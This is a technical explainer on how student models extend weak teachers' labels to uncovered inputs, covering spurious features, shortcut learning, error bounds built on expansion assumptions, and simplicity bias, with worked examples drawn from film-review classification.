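# Coverage expansion along the wrong similarity structure

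## How a student extends labels beyond its teacher's coverage

Coverage expansion occurs when a machine-learning model correctly labels kinds of input that its training labels left out. It matters because training a classifier ordinarily takes many hand-labelled examples, and for some tasks nobody has the time or expertise to label them. Weak supervision replaces the human labellers with a teacher, which can be a keyword rule, a small model, or a language model whose answers are used only when its confidence is high. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels because some of them are wrong. The student is the stronger, usually pretrained model that learns from them. The teacher typically abstains on part of the data. The inputs it labels are called covered, and the rest are called uncovered.

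The student trains only on covered inputs but must then label every input. It can label an uncovered input only by treating it as similar to covered ones. Coverage expansion works, sometimes surprisingly well, when the inputs the student treats as similar share a true label. Otherwise, the student gives wrong answers on uncovered inputs, where nobody has labels to check them against.

### One rule, two students

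*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates the problem with film reviews. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and abstains on all other reviews.

Rules of this sort can leave many cases uncovered. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two graduate students to list words that indicate a good or a bad review, and then classified 1,400 reviews by counting those words. A list of ten words left 75% of the reviews tied and a list of seventeen left 39%, largely because none of the words appeared in them. Reviewers also condemn films in sentences like "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which has no obviously negative word.

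Let y(x) be the true label of a review x and ỹ(x) its pseudolabel. Let S be the set of covered reviews and T the set of uncovered ones. Training looks for a classifier f that rarely disagrees with ỹ on S, but the developer wants one that rarely disagrees with y on S and T together. The training target therefore has both the wrong labels and the wrong region. S and T have no overlap, which rules out a common remedy for unrepresentative data, giving extra weight to the training examples that look most like the missing ones.

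Suppose that the student is a bag-of-words classifier. It counts how often each vocabulary word appears in a review, multiplies each count by a weight, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Training can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word a weight of zero. This student agrees with the teacher on every covered review, so there is nothing left to improve on the training objective. But it has only copied the teacher's rule, so on an uncovered review the total is always zero and the answer is no better than a guess. This outcome is not inevitable, because it also depends on the training procedure, as Lang and colleagues point out. For example, a penalty on large weights tends to shift some of the weight to words that often appear with "incredible".

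A student built on SentenceBERT can learn from the same reviews and pseudolabels. SentenceBERT is a pretrained language model that converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. The part of the student that learns from the pseudolabels is again a weighted sum, but no single entry in the vector stands for the word "incredible". To label reviews containing that word positive, the classifier has to rely on directions that they share with reviews calling a film superb or describing a fourth viewing, so it labels these reviews positive too. Lang and colleagues found that this student improves on the rule where the rule applies and does reasonably well where it abstains. They also derived error bounds from assumptions about how uncovered inputs neighbour covered ones.

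The two students differ in their learned similarity, meaning their tendency to give two inputs the same label. The representation and the training, rather than the pseudolabels, determine this tendency.

Pretraining does not guarantee that a student has a good similarity structure. In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) labelled documents by matching them against "seed" words, then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on those labels. BERT became highly confident about texts that contained a seed word, whether or not the label was right. As a control, they randomly flipped some of the true labels, with the same overall error rate and the same confusions between classes as the seed-word labels. When BERT was trained on these labels, its confidence was a good guide to which ones were correct. The problem was therefore the easily learned link between seed words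 and labels, not the amount of error. Deleting the seed words from the training texts reduced the problem considerably.

### Models as teachers

A teacher can also be a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As an analogy, they fine-tuned large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. The students usually outperformed their teachers, a result the researchers named weak-to-strong generalization. They suggested that weak labels only need to elicit what a strong model already knows.

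Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the performance of the same strong model after training on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, it typically recovered about a tenth.

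In these main experiments, the teacher labelled every training example, so coverage was complete. Burns and colleagues treat incomplete coverage as a related problem called easy-to-hard generalization, in which the teacher reliably labels an easy subset and leaves the hard examples unlabelled.

### When the similarity follows the wrong feature

Suppose instead that "incredible" occurred mostly in reviews of action films, where it described the stunts, and "horrible" mostly in reviews of romantic comedies. The pretrained vectors encode genre as well as opinion, so a rule that labels praise positive and a rule that labels action films positive would fit the pseudolabels about equally well. If the student learns the genre rule, it will label a hostile review of a car-chase film positive and a warm review of a romantic comedy negative. Like the successful SentenceBERT student, it extends labels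 to similar inputs, but the similarity it uses is genre, which is irrelevant to the task.

Here the reviewer's opinion is the core feature, the property that determines the true label everywhere. Genre is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. *DDB* (2025) draws the same distinction for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task is to identify blond people. Hair colour is the core feature, while gender and hair length are spurious because they correlate with blondness only as a result of which photographs the collection contains.

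Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a group as a combination of a true label and a value of the spurious feature. Two opinions and two genres therefore give four groups. The minority group contains the inputs that break the usual link between opinion and genre, which are hostile reviews of action films and warm reviews of romantic comedies. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, apply these ideas to teachers and students, using the standard example of cows, which usually stand in pastures, and camels, which usually stand in deserts. In their set-up, the core feature describes the animal, and a separate group feature records whether the background is typical for that animal. The minority fraction can differ between the data that trained the teacher and the data the teacher then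 labels.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a minority. If genre predicts the wrong label for 5% of the reviews, a student that relies on genre alone is right 95% of the time but wrong about every review in that 5%. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) rejects both majority-group and average accuracy because a model can score high on either by using the spurious feature. A PGR computed from average accuracy has the same weakness. The usual alternative is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group.

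Average and worst-group accuracy can be very far apart. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of unaltered photographs, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both classifiers learned from the datasets' own labels rather than a weak teacher's, so better labels alone would not have removed the problem.

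Researchers call this pattern shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it learned location and ignored shape. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over location, though people assume that shape is what matters.

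### Three forms of failure

In the genre example, a spurious feature takes the place of the core one. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found such features in real film reviews. They trained a simple classifier on review sentences, and it gave "Spielberg" a strong positive weight and the name of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, a larger negative weight than "failure". If Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may well label its reviews positive. Those reviews would be minority examples in the terms of *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), because they share a spurious attribute with the majority but have a different label.

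A label can also cross a true class boundary when the training data contains no misleading correlation, because the representation places opposites, such as a sentence and its negation, close together. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. In eight of nine text-embedding models, the negation was closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth they were equally close. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. A student that extends labels to nearby sentences in such a representation will tend to give a sentence and its negation the same label.

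But the headline is a harsher case than most. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, Cao found that the paraphrase was nearer than the negation 77% of the time. Reweighting the dimensions of the vectors also made the models noticeably more sensitive to negation, so the vectors do contain information about negation, but it has little effect on how near they are to each other.

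A model can get a hard or unfamiliar case wrong because it superficially resembles one the model already handles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the departure day to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain, and altered 29 other riddles similarly. Nine language models, running without extended reasoning, answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people answered 50.5% and 80.5% correctly. Since the altered questions seem easier, resemblance is a more likely cause of the models' errors than difficulty. Consistent with this, the better a model could recite a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. No teacher supplied pseudolabels in this experiment, so it illustrates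 the error but does not measure how often weak supervision produces it. The models' drop in accuracy also varied considerably and was smallest in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Goal misgeneralization is a counterpart to these failures in agents that act in an environment. The agent stays capable but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Why ordinary validation misses them

Developers usually check a classifier on validation data, a random portion of the labelled examples that they hold back from training. Under weak supervision, the teacher labels only the covered examples, so the validation data contain only covered inputs with the teacher's labels.

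Testing on held-back reviews would not reveal that a student goes by genre. Every held-back review contains "incredible" or "horrible", and in the hypothetical data most of the "incredible" ones are about action films, so a student that goes by opinion would give nearly the same answers and earn nearly the same score. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with images of stars and moons, which a classifier can separate by shape, location or number of white pixels. Finding out which rule it uses requires test images that break the training pattern, because all three rules give the same answers on images that follow it.

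Negation is worse, because a student can score higher on validation by making the error. The word rule labels "not an incredible film" positive, so a student is marked right for ignoring "not" and wrong for reading the phrase correctly. If the teacher abstains on hard cases, the validation set contains none of them.

Relying on the teacher's labels measurably hurts the student even when coverage is complete. When Burns and colleagues stopped training their students at the point of highest accuracy on true labels, PGR on language tasks was about 10 percentage points higher than when they stopped at the best score on weak labels. They call using true labels this way cheating, because no such labels exist in the situation they care about. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reports that many weak supervision methods that appear to need only weak labels also use a substantial number of clean validation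 examples, for early stopping among other things. Training directly on those clean examples gave better results than those methods did on most of the datasets once there were more than ten examples per class.

Clean labels for covered inputs would fix only part of this problem. They would expose the mistake about "not an incredible film", but they would barely change the genre student's score, because there are few covered reviews in which genre and opinion don't follow the usual pattern. A useful check needs true labels from the uncovered region, including enough examples from the minority group. The mix of examples within that group also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when that mix changed. People can label a few hundred more film reviews,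 but they may be unable to supply reliable labels for the tasks that prompted the work of Burns and colleagues, such as judging whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run.

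## What error bounds assume about neighbouring inputs

When nobody can reliably label the uncovered inputs, a developer might still try to prove that the student does well on them. Any such proof needs an assumption about how uncovered inputs relate to covered ones. Lang and colleagues state their assumption precisely enough to work out when it fails, and a wrong similarity structure can violate it in more than one way.

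### The bound for uncovered inputs

The theorem treats each true class separately, so this example uses only film reviews whose true label is negative. T is the set of uncovered reviews. The covered reviews are split into G, which the teacher correctly labels negative, and B, which it wrongly labels positive. The teacher's error rate α is B's share of the covered negative reviews, and it must be below one half.

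The analyst then chooses a neighbourhood for every input. A text's neighbourhood could be all its fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose vectors lie within a certain distance of its own. Any choice works as long as it is symmetric, meaning that if one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

A student is robust at a review if it gives the review and all its neighbours the same label, even if that label is wrong. The non-robust mass ρ is the share of T on which the student is not robust.

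Lang and colleagues assume that the data satisfy (c, q)-expansion. This condition applies to sets of reviews in T that a student of the kind in use could robustly get wrong. If such a set makes up more than a share q of T, its neighbours must make up more than c times that share of G. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.05, for example, the neighbours of a set containing half of T must make up more than 40% of G, while a set containing 5% of T or less need not have any neighbours in G. The sets that such a student could robustly get right must expand into B in the same way.

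Finally, let e be the training error, the share of covered negative reviews on which the student disagrees with the teacher. If

e + ρ < c(1 − q − α)

then the student's error on T is at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × ρ + max(q, (e − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

### Why mistakes on uncovered inputs raise the training error

The student never trains on T, but its training error still limits its mistakes there because reviews in T have neighbours in the training data. Suppose the student robustly mislabels a share u of the reviews in T as positive, and u is larger than q.

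1. By expansion, the neighbours of these reviews make up more than cu of G.
2. Because the student is robust at these reviews, it calls their neighbours positive too.
3. The teacher labelled the neighbours in G negative, so each of them counts as a training error. G makes up 1 − α of the covered negative reviews, so this adds at least c(1 − α)u to e.
4. The student robustly gets a further share of T right, 1 − ρ − u. It also calls the neighbours of those reviews negative, including the ones in B, which the teacher labelled positive. The student is correct there, but training still counts a disagreement, which adds at least cα(1 − ρ − u) to e.

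Together these steps give e ≥ c(1 − α)u + cα(1 − ρ − u). Solving for u and counting every non-robust review as a mistake gives the bound. The maximum with q covers the case where u is too small for expansion to apply. The condition on e + ρ rules out a student that robustly gets almost all of T wrong, because its correct answers would form too small a set to expand.

The fourth step relies on the assumption about B. Without that assumption, Lang and colleagues also prove a looser bound, ρ + max(q, e/(c(1 − α))), which needs only the correctly labelled neighbours.

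Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of the covered reviews, the training error is also 0.1, and q is 0.05. The table varies the other two quantities.

| Non-robust mass ρ | Expansion c | e + ρ | c(1 − q − α) | Bound on uncovered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.085 | none |

In the first row, the non-robust reviews contribute 1.125 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The fraction in the second term is only 0.03, so q replaces it and the total is about 0.07. The looser bound gives 0.16 for the same student. Raising the non-robust mass to 0.3 doesn't change the second term, but it raises the total to 0.39, not far below the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. In the third row the condition fails, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The looser bound doesn't require that condition, but it exceeds 1 in this row, so it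 guarantees nothing either.

Requiring the student to give a review and all its neighbours the same label is strict, since a single odd paraphrase can break it. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a version of the bound in which the student may label up to a fraction η of a review's neighbours differently from the review itself. If a student gives a review and a random neighbour different labels 1% of the time on average, then with η = 0.2 at most 5% of the reviews can be non-robust. But this version also requires expansion to hold after a fraction η of the links between neighbours is removed, so expansion cannot depend on a few unusual links.

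### Where a wrong similarity enters

The neighbourhoods may cross a class boundary. If a review and its negation are neighbours, a student that labels both correctly is not robust at either. Suppose 30% of the uncovered negative reviews have a positive neighbour. A perfect student would disagree with the teacher only where the teacher is wrong, so its training error would be 0.1, and its non-robust mass would be 0.3. With these values, which are in the second row of the table, the best available bound on the student's error is 39%, even though it makes no mistakes.

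Neighbourhoods based on the distance between vectors could easily have this fault, since Cao found that a sentence and its negation have vectors that are close together. Shrinking the neighbourhoods would remove some of the bad pairs, but it would also cut links between uncovered and covered reviews, which lowers c.

Even when the neighbourhoods are sensible, the student may label neighbouring inputs differently. When Lang and colleagues trained the bag-of-words student on IMDb film reviews with true labels, it reached 84.9% accuracy. With the word rule's labels, it labelled every uncovered review negative and reached 50.1%. A paraphrase can link an uncovered positive review to a version containing "incredible", but this student gives the two different labels. It is non-robust wherever such a link exists, so the bound is correspondingly weak.

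The opposite mismatch can also occur. A student that labels reviews by genre is perfectly robust under paraphrase, because a paraphrase of an action-film review is still about an action film. Its non-robust mass is zero, so measuring its robustness to paraphrase would not reveal its mistake. Only the expansion assumption can protect against this error.

That assumption fails when a large uncovered group has few correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose that action films account for half of T but only 5% of G, because critics of action films rarely write "horrible". The neighbours of that half make up at most 5% of G, so c is at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, as in the third row of the table. The genre student gets half of T wrong while disagreeing with the teacher on only 5% of G. If it agrees with the teacher everywhere else, its training error is 4.5%, and the looser bound is 0.5, which equals its true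 error. The bound therefore holds, but a student with a very low training error can still do no better than guessing on uncovered negative reviews.

The bound can hold even if the student is wrong about every member of a small group. It is never lower than q, so the 7% guarantee in the first row allows this for a group making up 5% of T. The theorem lets an analyst divide the inputs more finely, for example by genre as well as opinion, but each group then needs its own covered examples, expansion and low training error. A group with almost no covered examples cannot meet these requirements.

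### The separation assumption

An earlier paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020), makes the assumption about class boundaries explicit. It studies student models that learn from a previous model's pseudolabels. The analysis starts with a set of permitted changes to an input, such as small perturbations and the alterations developers use to vary training images. Two inputs are neighbours if permitted changes to each can produce the same result.

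Their separation assumption is that the true label rarely changes under these alterations. More exactly, at most a share μ of inputs have a permitted alteration with a different true label. They also assume that the teacher is wrong on less than a third of each class and that small sets expand by a factor c greater than 3. This c measures how much a set grows within its own class, so its values are not comparable with those in the table above. For a student that minimizes a weighted sum of disagreement with the pseudolabels and inconsistency between altered versions, they prove that

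student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With a teacher error of 0.1, c = 5 and perfect separation, the bound on the student's error is 0.05, half the teacher's error. If permitted alterations can change the true label of just 2% of inputs, the second term adds 0.05, which raises the bound to the teacher's error and leaves no guaranteed improvement.

Wei and colleagues expect μ to be small or negligible, which is reasonable for tiny changes to a photograph but less obvious for text, where adding one word can reverse the meaning. They note that more aggressive alterations enlarge the neighbourhoods and so increase c, which could explain why such alterations help in practice. But larger neighbourhoods are more likely to reach another class, so an analyst cannot raise c indefinitely without raising μ.

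Evidence for the expansion assumption comes from images made by BigGAN, a generator of synthetic photographs. For typical misclassified images, a search of everything the generator could produce found correctly classified images much closer than any in a training set of 100,000. The neighbours the theory requires may therefore exist among all possible inputs even when no training set contains them.

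Lang and colleagues do not need a separate μ, because they measure the robustness of the student itself. Their bound still depends on separation through ρ, since a student can be both correct and robust at an input only if all the input's neighbours share its true label. Their bound is better suited to partial coverage. Applying the earlier bound would mean counting each abstention as a teacher mistake, which rules out any case where a third or more of a class is uncovered.

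Researchers still rely on assumptions of this kind. *COSMOS* (2026) trains models across many participants who exchange only pseudolabels, and its guarantee assumes expansion, robustness and a limit on pseudolabel errors.

### Two labellings that no student can tell apart

Developers usually have plenty of unlabelled inputs, but in general they cannot use these to find the right similarity structure without already assuming it.

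Suppose two possible true labellings, y₁ and y₂, agree on every covered input, and the input frequencies and the teacher's pseudolabels are the same whichever labelling is true. The student then receives identical training data in both cases, so training produces the same classifier. On any uncovered input where y₁ and y₂ differ, that classifier is wrong under at least one of them. If they differ on a share d of the uncovered inputs, the classifier's error rates on uncovered inputs under the two labellings add up to at least d, so one of them is at least d/2. A larger model or more unlabelled data would not lower this bound. When there are two classes and the labellings differ on every uncovered input, every possible student has an error of at least 50% on those inputs under one of the labellings.

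If every covered action-film review is favourable and every covered romantic-comedy review is hostile, opinion and genre divide the covered reviews identically. Separation holds for both labellings, because paraphrasing a review changes neither its opinion nor its genre. Expansion fails for opinion, because hostile reviews of action films have no correctly labelled neighbours. It can hold for genre, which puts those reviews in the same class as the covered action-film reviews. A developer who assumes expansion here is in effect assuming that the task is to recognize genre.

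*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects formal results of this kind. Domain adaptation concerns learners that have labels for one set of inputs, the source, and must label another, the target. Here, the covered inputs are the source and the uncovered inputs are the target. One theorem shows that the learner's target error can exceed one half with high probability, even when the same true labelling rule applies to both sets and the two are hard to distinguish by a standard measure of difference between distributions. Guaranteeing low target error also requires that a single classifier of the kind under consideration does well on both sets, which source labels alone cannot establish.

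*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) examines an easier situation, in which the labelled examples come from the whole distribution. It analyses how many labels a learner would save by knowing exactly how the inputs are distributed. In its simplest problem, the inputs are points on a line, and the true label switches at one unknown threshold. To keep the error below 1% with 95% confidence, about 300 labelled examples are enough without knowing the distribution, and about 185 are enough with it. For any smooth distribution, the saving in this problem is at most a factor of about two.

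The proof of that limit resembles the argument about y₁ and y₂. After the learner has seen its labels, the threshold could still lie anywhere in the gap between the last point with one label and the first point with the other. Any answer the learner gives is accurate only for thresholds in a short stretch of that gap. More labels narrow the gap when they come from the whole line, but under partial coverage the gap can be the entire uncovered region, and more pseudolabels from the same teacher do not narrow it.

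Ben-David and colleagues conclude that unlabelled data make a substantial difference only under strong assumptions about how labels relate to inputs. A common assumption is that each class forms a cluster, which suggests placing the boundary where inputs are sparsest. They show that this can mislead even when each class is a single cluster. For two bell-shaped clusters of different widths, the boundary at the sparsest point has an error of about 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the best boundary. They also prove that if a learner uses unlabelled data to discard every classifier close to the truth, no number of labelled examples can correct the mistake.

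Other theoretical results are more optimistic. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) identifies large classes of problems in which adding unlabelled data significantly improves learning. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) challenges the belief that unlabelled data only marginally reduce the number of labels needed unless labels and inputs satisfy some compatibility assumption. But the learners in these papers, too, receive labels from the whole distribution, so the results do not remove the difficulty with a region that the teacher never labels.

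A better objection to the argument about two labellings is that it concerns the worst case. A pretrained student does not treat all labellings as equally plausible, and a model trained on human writing probably represents opinion more readily than most of the arbitrary ways to divide up reviews. Coverage expansion could therefore work often even if the argument is correct. But when the training data fit two labellings equally well, the student's success depends on what it learned in pretraining, and whether that favours the right labelling has to be tested.

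### Checking expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their assumptions on IMDb reviews, using 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The student was a SentenceBERT classifier, and the word rule covered only 6% of the reviews.

They defined a review's neighbours as the texts that a pretrained paraphrase model could produce from it. They found uncovered neighbours of a covered review by preventing the model from using "incredible" or "horrible". To find a correctly labelled neighbour of a wrongly labelled review, they then had GPT-4 rewrite the uncovered paraphrase to include the appropriate word. They kept only the paraphrases that a classifier trained on true labels assigned to the original class.

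Expansion depends on the worst set of mistakes any student could make, and finding that set exactly is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues instead trained five students on different random subsets of the covered data, measured the expansion of each one's mistakes and correct answers, and took the lowest values. The table shows these values with the largest errors from the five runs.

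| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error on covered reviews | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's training error | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Expansion into correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion into wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on uncovered error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Actual uncovered error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

These bounds come from a version of the theorem with separate expansion values for the two kinds of neighbour. Both bounds are below 0.5, and the student did better than each. For positive reviews, the bound is close to the actual error. This is evidence that paraphrases connect covered and uncovered reviews in roughly the way the theorem requires, even at very low coverage.

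The figures are not full guarantees, however, because Lang and colleagues computed them without the non-robust mass. This omission matters a great deal for negative reviews, where the expansion is only 0.16. The theorem's condition then allows a non-robust mass of about 2%, and each percentage point would add roughly four points to the bound. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about wrongly labelled neighbours. Without it, the looser bound would be about 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, both worse than guessing.

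The screening step removes paraphrases that appear to have changed class, so the experiment does not estimate how often these neighbourhoods cross a class boundary. The effect of such paraphrases on a correct student would appear in the non-robust mass. The five students were also trained on overlapping data from one collection and may make similar mistakes, so a differently trained student could have a set of errors that expands much less.

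A companion theorem for covered inputs did well in the same experiment. It concerns pseudolabel correction, in which the student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes. For negative reviews, the bound was 0.05 and the student's actual error was 0.04, both below the teacher's error of 0.11. For positive reviews, the bound was 0.37 and the student's error was 0.35, both above the teacher's 0.33. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies this theorem to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images, and reports a bound of 0.32 and an actual error of 0.17. Neither comparison tests the bound for uncovered inputs.

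Lang and colleagues present their procedure as evidence that the assumptions can hold, not as a tool for developers. It requires true labels to separate the classes, identify the teacher's and student's mistakes, and train the classifier that screens the paraphrases. It also requires a model that can generate paraphrases in the uncovered region. A developer with true labels for a sample of uncovered reviews could skip the procedure and measure the student's error on them directly.

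## Why training favours simple features

When two labellings fit the covered inputs equally well, the labels don't determine which one a student learns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its training error fastest. Networks trained this way tend to rely on the simplest feature that fits the labels, which is called simplicity bias. This bias appears in networks that start from random weights, so it doesn't depend on pretraining. It can even make a network rely on a simpler feature that fits the labels less well.

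### Predictivity, simplicity and availability

Three properties of a feature affect whether a network will use it. The first is predictivity, which is how often the feature gives the right label in the training data. If genre matches the reviewer's opinion in 95% of reviews, its predictivity is 0.95.

A feature is simpler when getting from the input to the label takes less computation. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, so a feature that needs one cut-off is simpler than a feature that needs six. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) instead measures how long gradient training takes to learn the feature.

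The third property is how strongly the feature is present in the input. When a bird is small in a photograph, the background covers far more pixels than the bird does.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, combine simplicity and strength into availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature. An experimenter can set availability and predictivity separately when constructing a dataset, but it is harder to separate them by measuring a model. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased.

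### A 95% cue against a perfect one

Suppose that a reviewer's opinion depends on wording and tone together. Sincere praise and sarcastic condemnation are favourable, while sarcastic praise and sincere condemnation are hostile. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule: a review is favourable if it contains praise or is sarcastic, but not both. Suppose also that 95% of favourable reviews are about action films and 95% of hostile ones are about romantic comedies. A set of 2,000 reviews might look like this:

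| Wording | Tone | Opinion | Action films | Romantic comedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Sincere | Favourable | 475 | 25 |
| Condemnation | Sarcastic | Favourable | 475 | 25 |
| Praise | Sarcastic | Hostile | 25 | 475 |
| Condemnation | Sincere | Hostile | 25 | 475 |

Wording alone predicts whether a review is hostile no better than a guess, because half of the reviews that contain praise are hostile. Tone alone is no better. Wording and tone together always give the right answer, and genre alone gives it 95% of the time.

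Each feature and the label can be coded as +1 or −1. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero for every review, so the gradient on a feature's weight is proportional to the average of the feature times the label. This average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for genre and zero for both wording and tone. A classifier that only adds up weighted features therefore begins by learning only genre. A network with a hidden layer can also learn the combination of wording and tone, but this starts more slowly than learning genre because neither feature is correlated with the label on its own.

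Once the network has learned to use genre, it learns the XOR rule even more slowly. A network that makes the best use of genre predicts the label that usually goes with a review's genre with 95% confidence, so its error is 0.05 on majority reviews and 0.95 on minority reviews. The average error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start. The gradient towards the XOR rule is therefore 19% of what it would be without the shortcut, and half of it comes from the 5% of reviews in the minority group.

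Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the minority share. For a cue that is right 99% of the time, the factor is about 4%. If genre and opinion agree in every covered review, the factor is zero, and training no longer pushes a student that has fully learned genre to learn anything else.

### How the shortcut wins in the XOR model

This calculation assumes that the network has already learned the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse the whole training run under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples.

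Each input consists of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The first two determine the label by the XOR rule, the third is the shortcut, and the rest are random noise. The network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and passes the result to the output with its own weight. Both layers train together, using fresh examples at every step.

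The theorem assumes small initial weights, large batches, and a number of hidden units that grows with d within certain limits. Its most restrictive assumption is that the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d, so the shortcut becomes almost perfectly predictive as d grows. Under these assumptions, training goes through three phases.

1. Very quickly, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. Every active unit now pushes the answer towards the shortcut's label.
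2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR component grows at a similar percentage rate, but an additional constant push is smaller for it by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network gives the shortcut's answer on almost every input.
3. For most of the run, the network is confidently right on the majority and about equally confidently wrong on the minority. Growth of the shortcut weights slows, because few majority errors remain to drive it. The XOR component needs those errors too, so its growth is now exponentially suppressed. Minority errors are large, but there are too few of them to compensate.

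As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens after roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

A cue that is right exactly 95% of the time falls outside the theorem, because its minority share doesn't shrink. The analysis of the first two phases still applies, but in the third, the shortcut weights should stop growing once the network's confidence matches the cue's reliability, which leaves the minority examples some influence. For an idealized single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR component then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. That rate is 0.28 for a 95% cue and 0.09 for a 99% cue, so the XOR rule would take about three times as long to overtake the 99% cue.

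Their simulations, with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, are consistent with this explanation. When the minority share was 10%, the XOR component stayed suppressed throughout the run they show. When the share was large enough, several units learned the XOR rule around step 500, but other units kept the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues found something similar with parity rules, which extend XOR to more than two inputs. Given unlimited fresh data, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. They too retained the shortcut, in a largely separate set of units. With limited data, slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance. A network may therefore eventually come to rely on the core feature over an imperfect shortcut, but a developer may run out of data or stop training before then.

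### Earlier experiments

Six years earlier, Shah and colleagues had run an experiment similar to the film-review example. Each input had 50 features. One was a linear cue that could predict the label correctly at most 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 determined the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes, so using it required six cut-offs. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data.

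Shah and colleagues tested which features the networks used by randomizing one set of features at a time across the test examples, which breaks that set's link with the label. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomized the linear cue, but didn't change when they randomized all the banded features. Yet the same networks reached 100% accuracy when trained on the banded features alone, so neither their size nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning these features.

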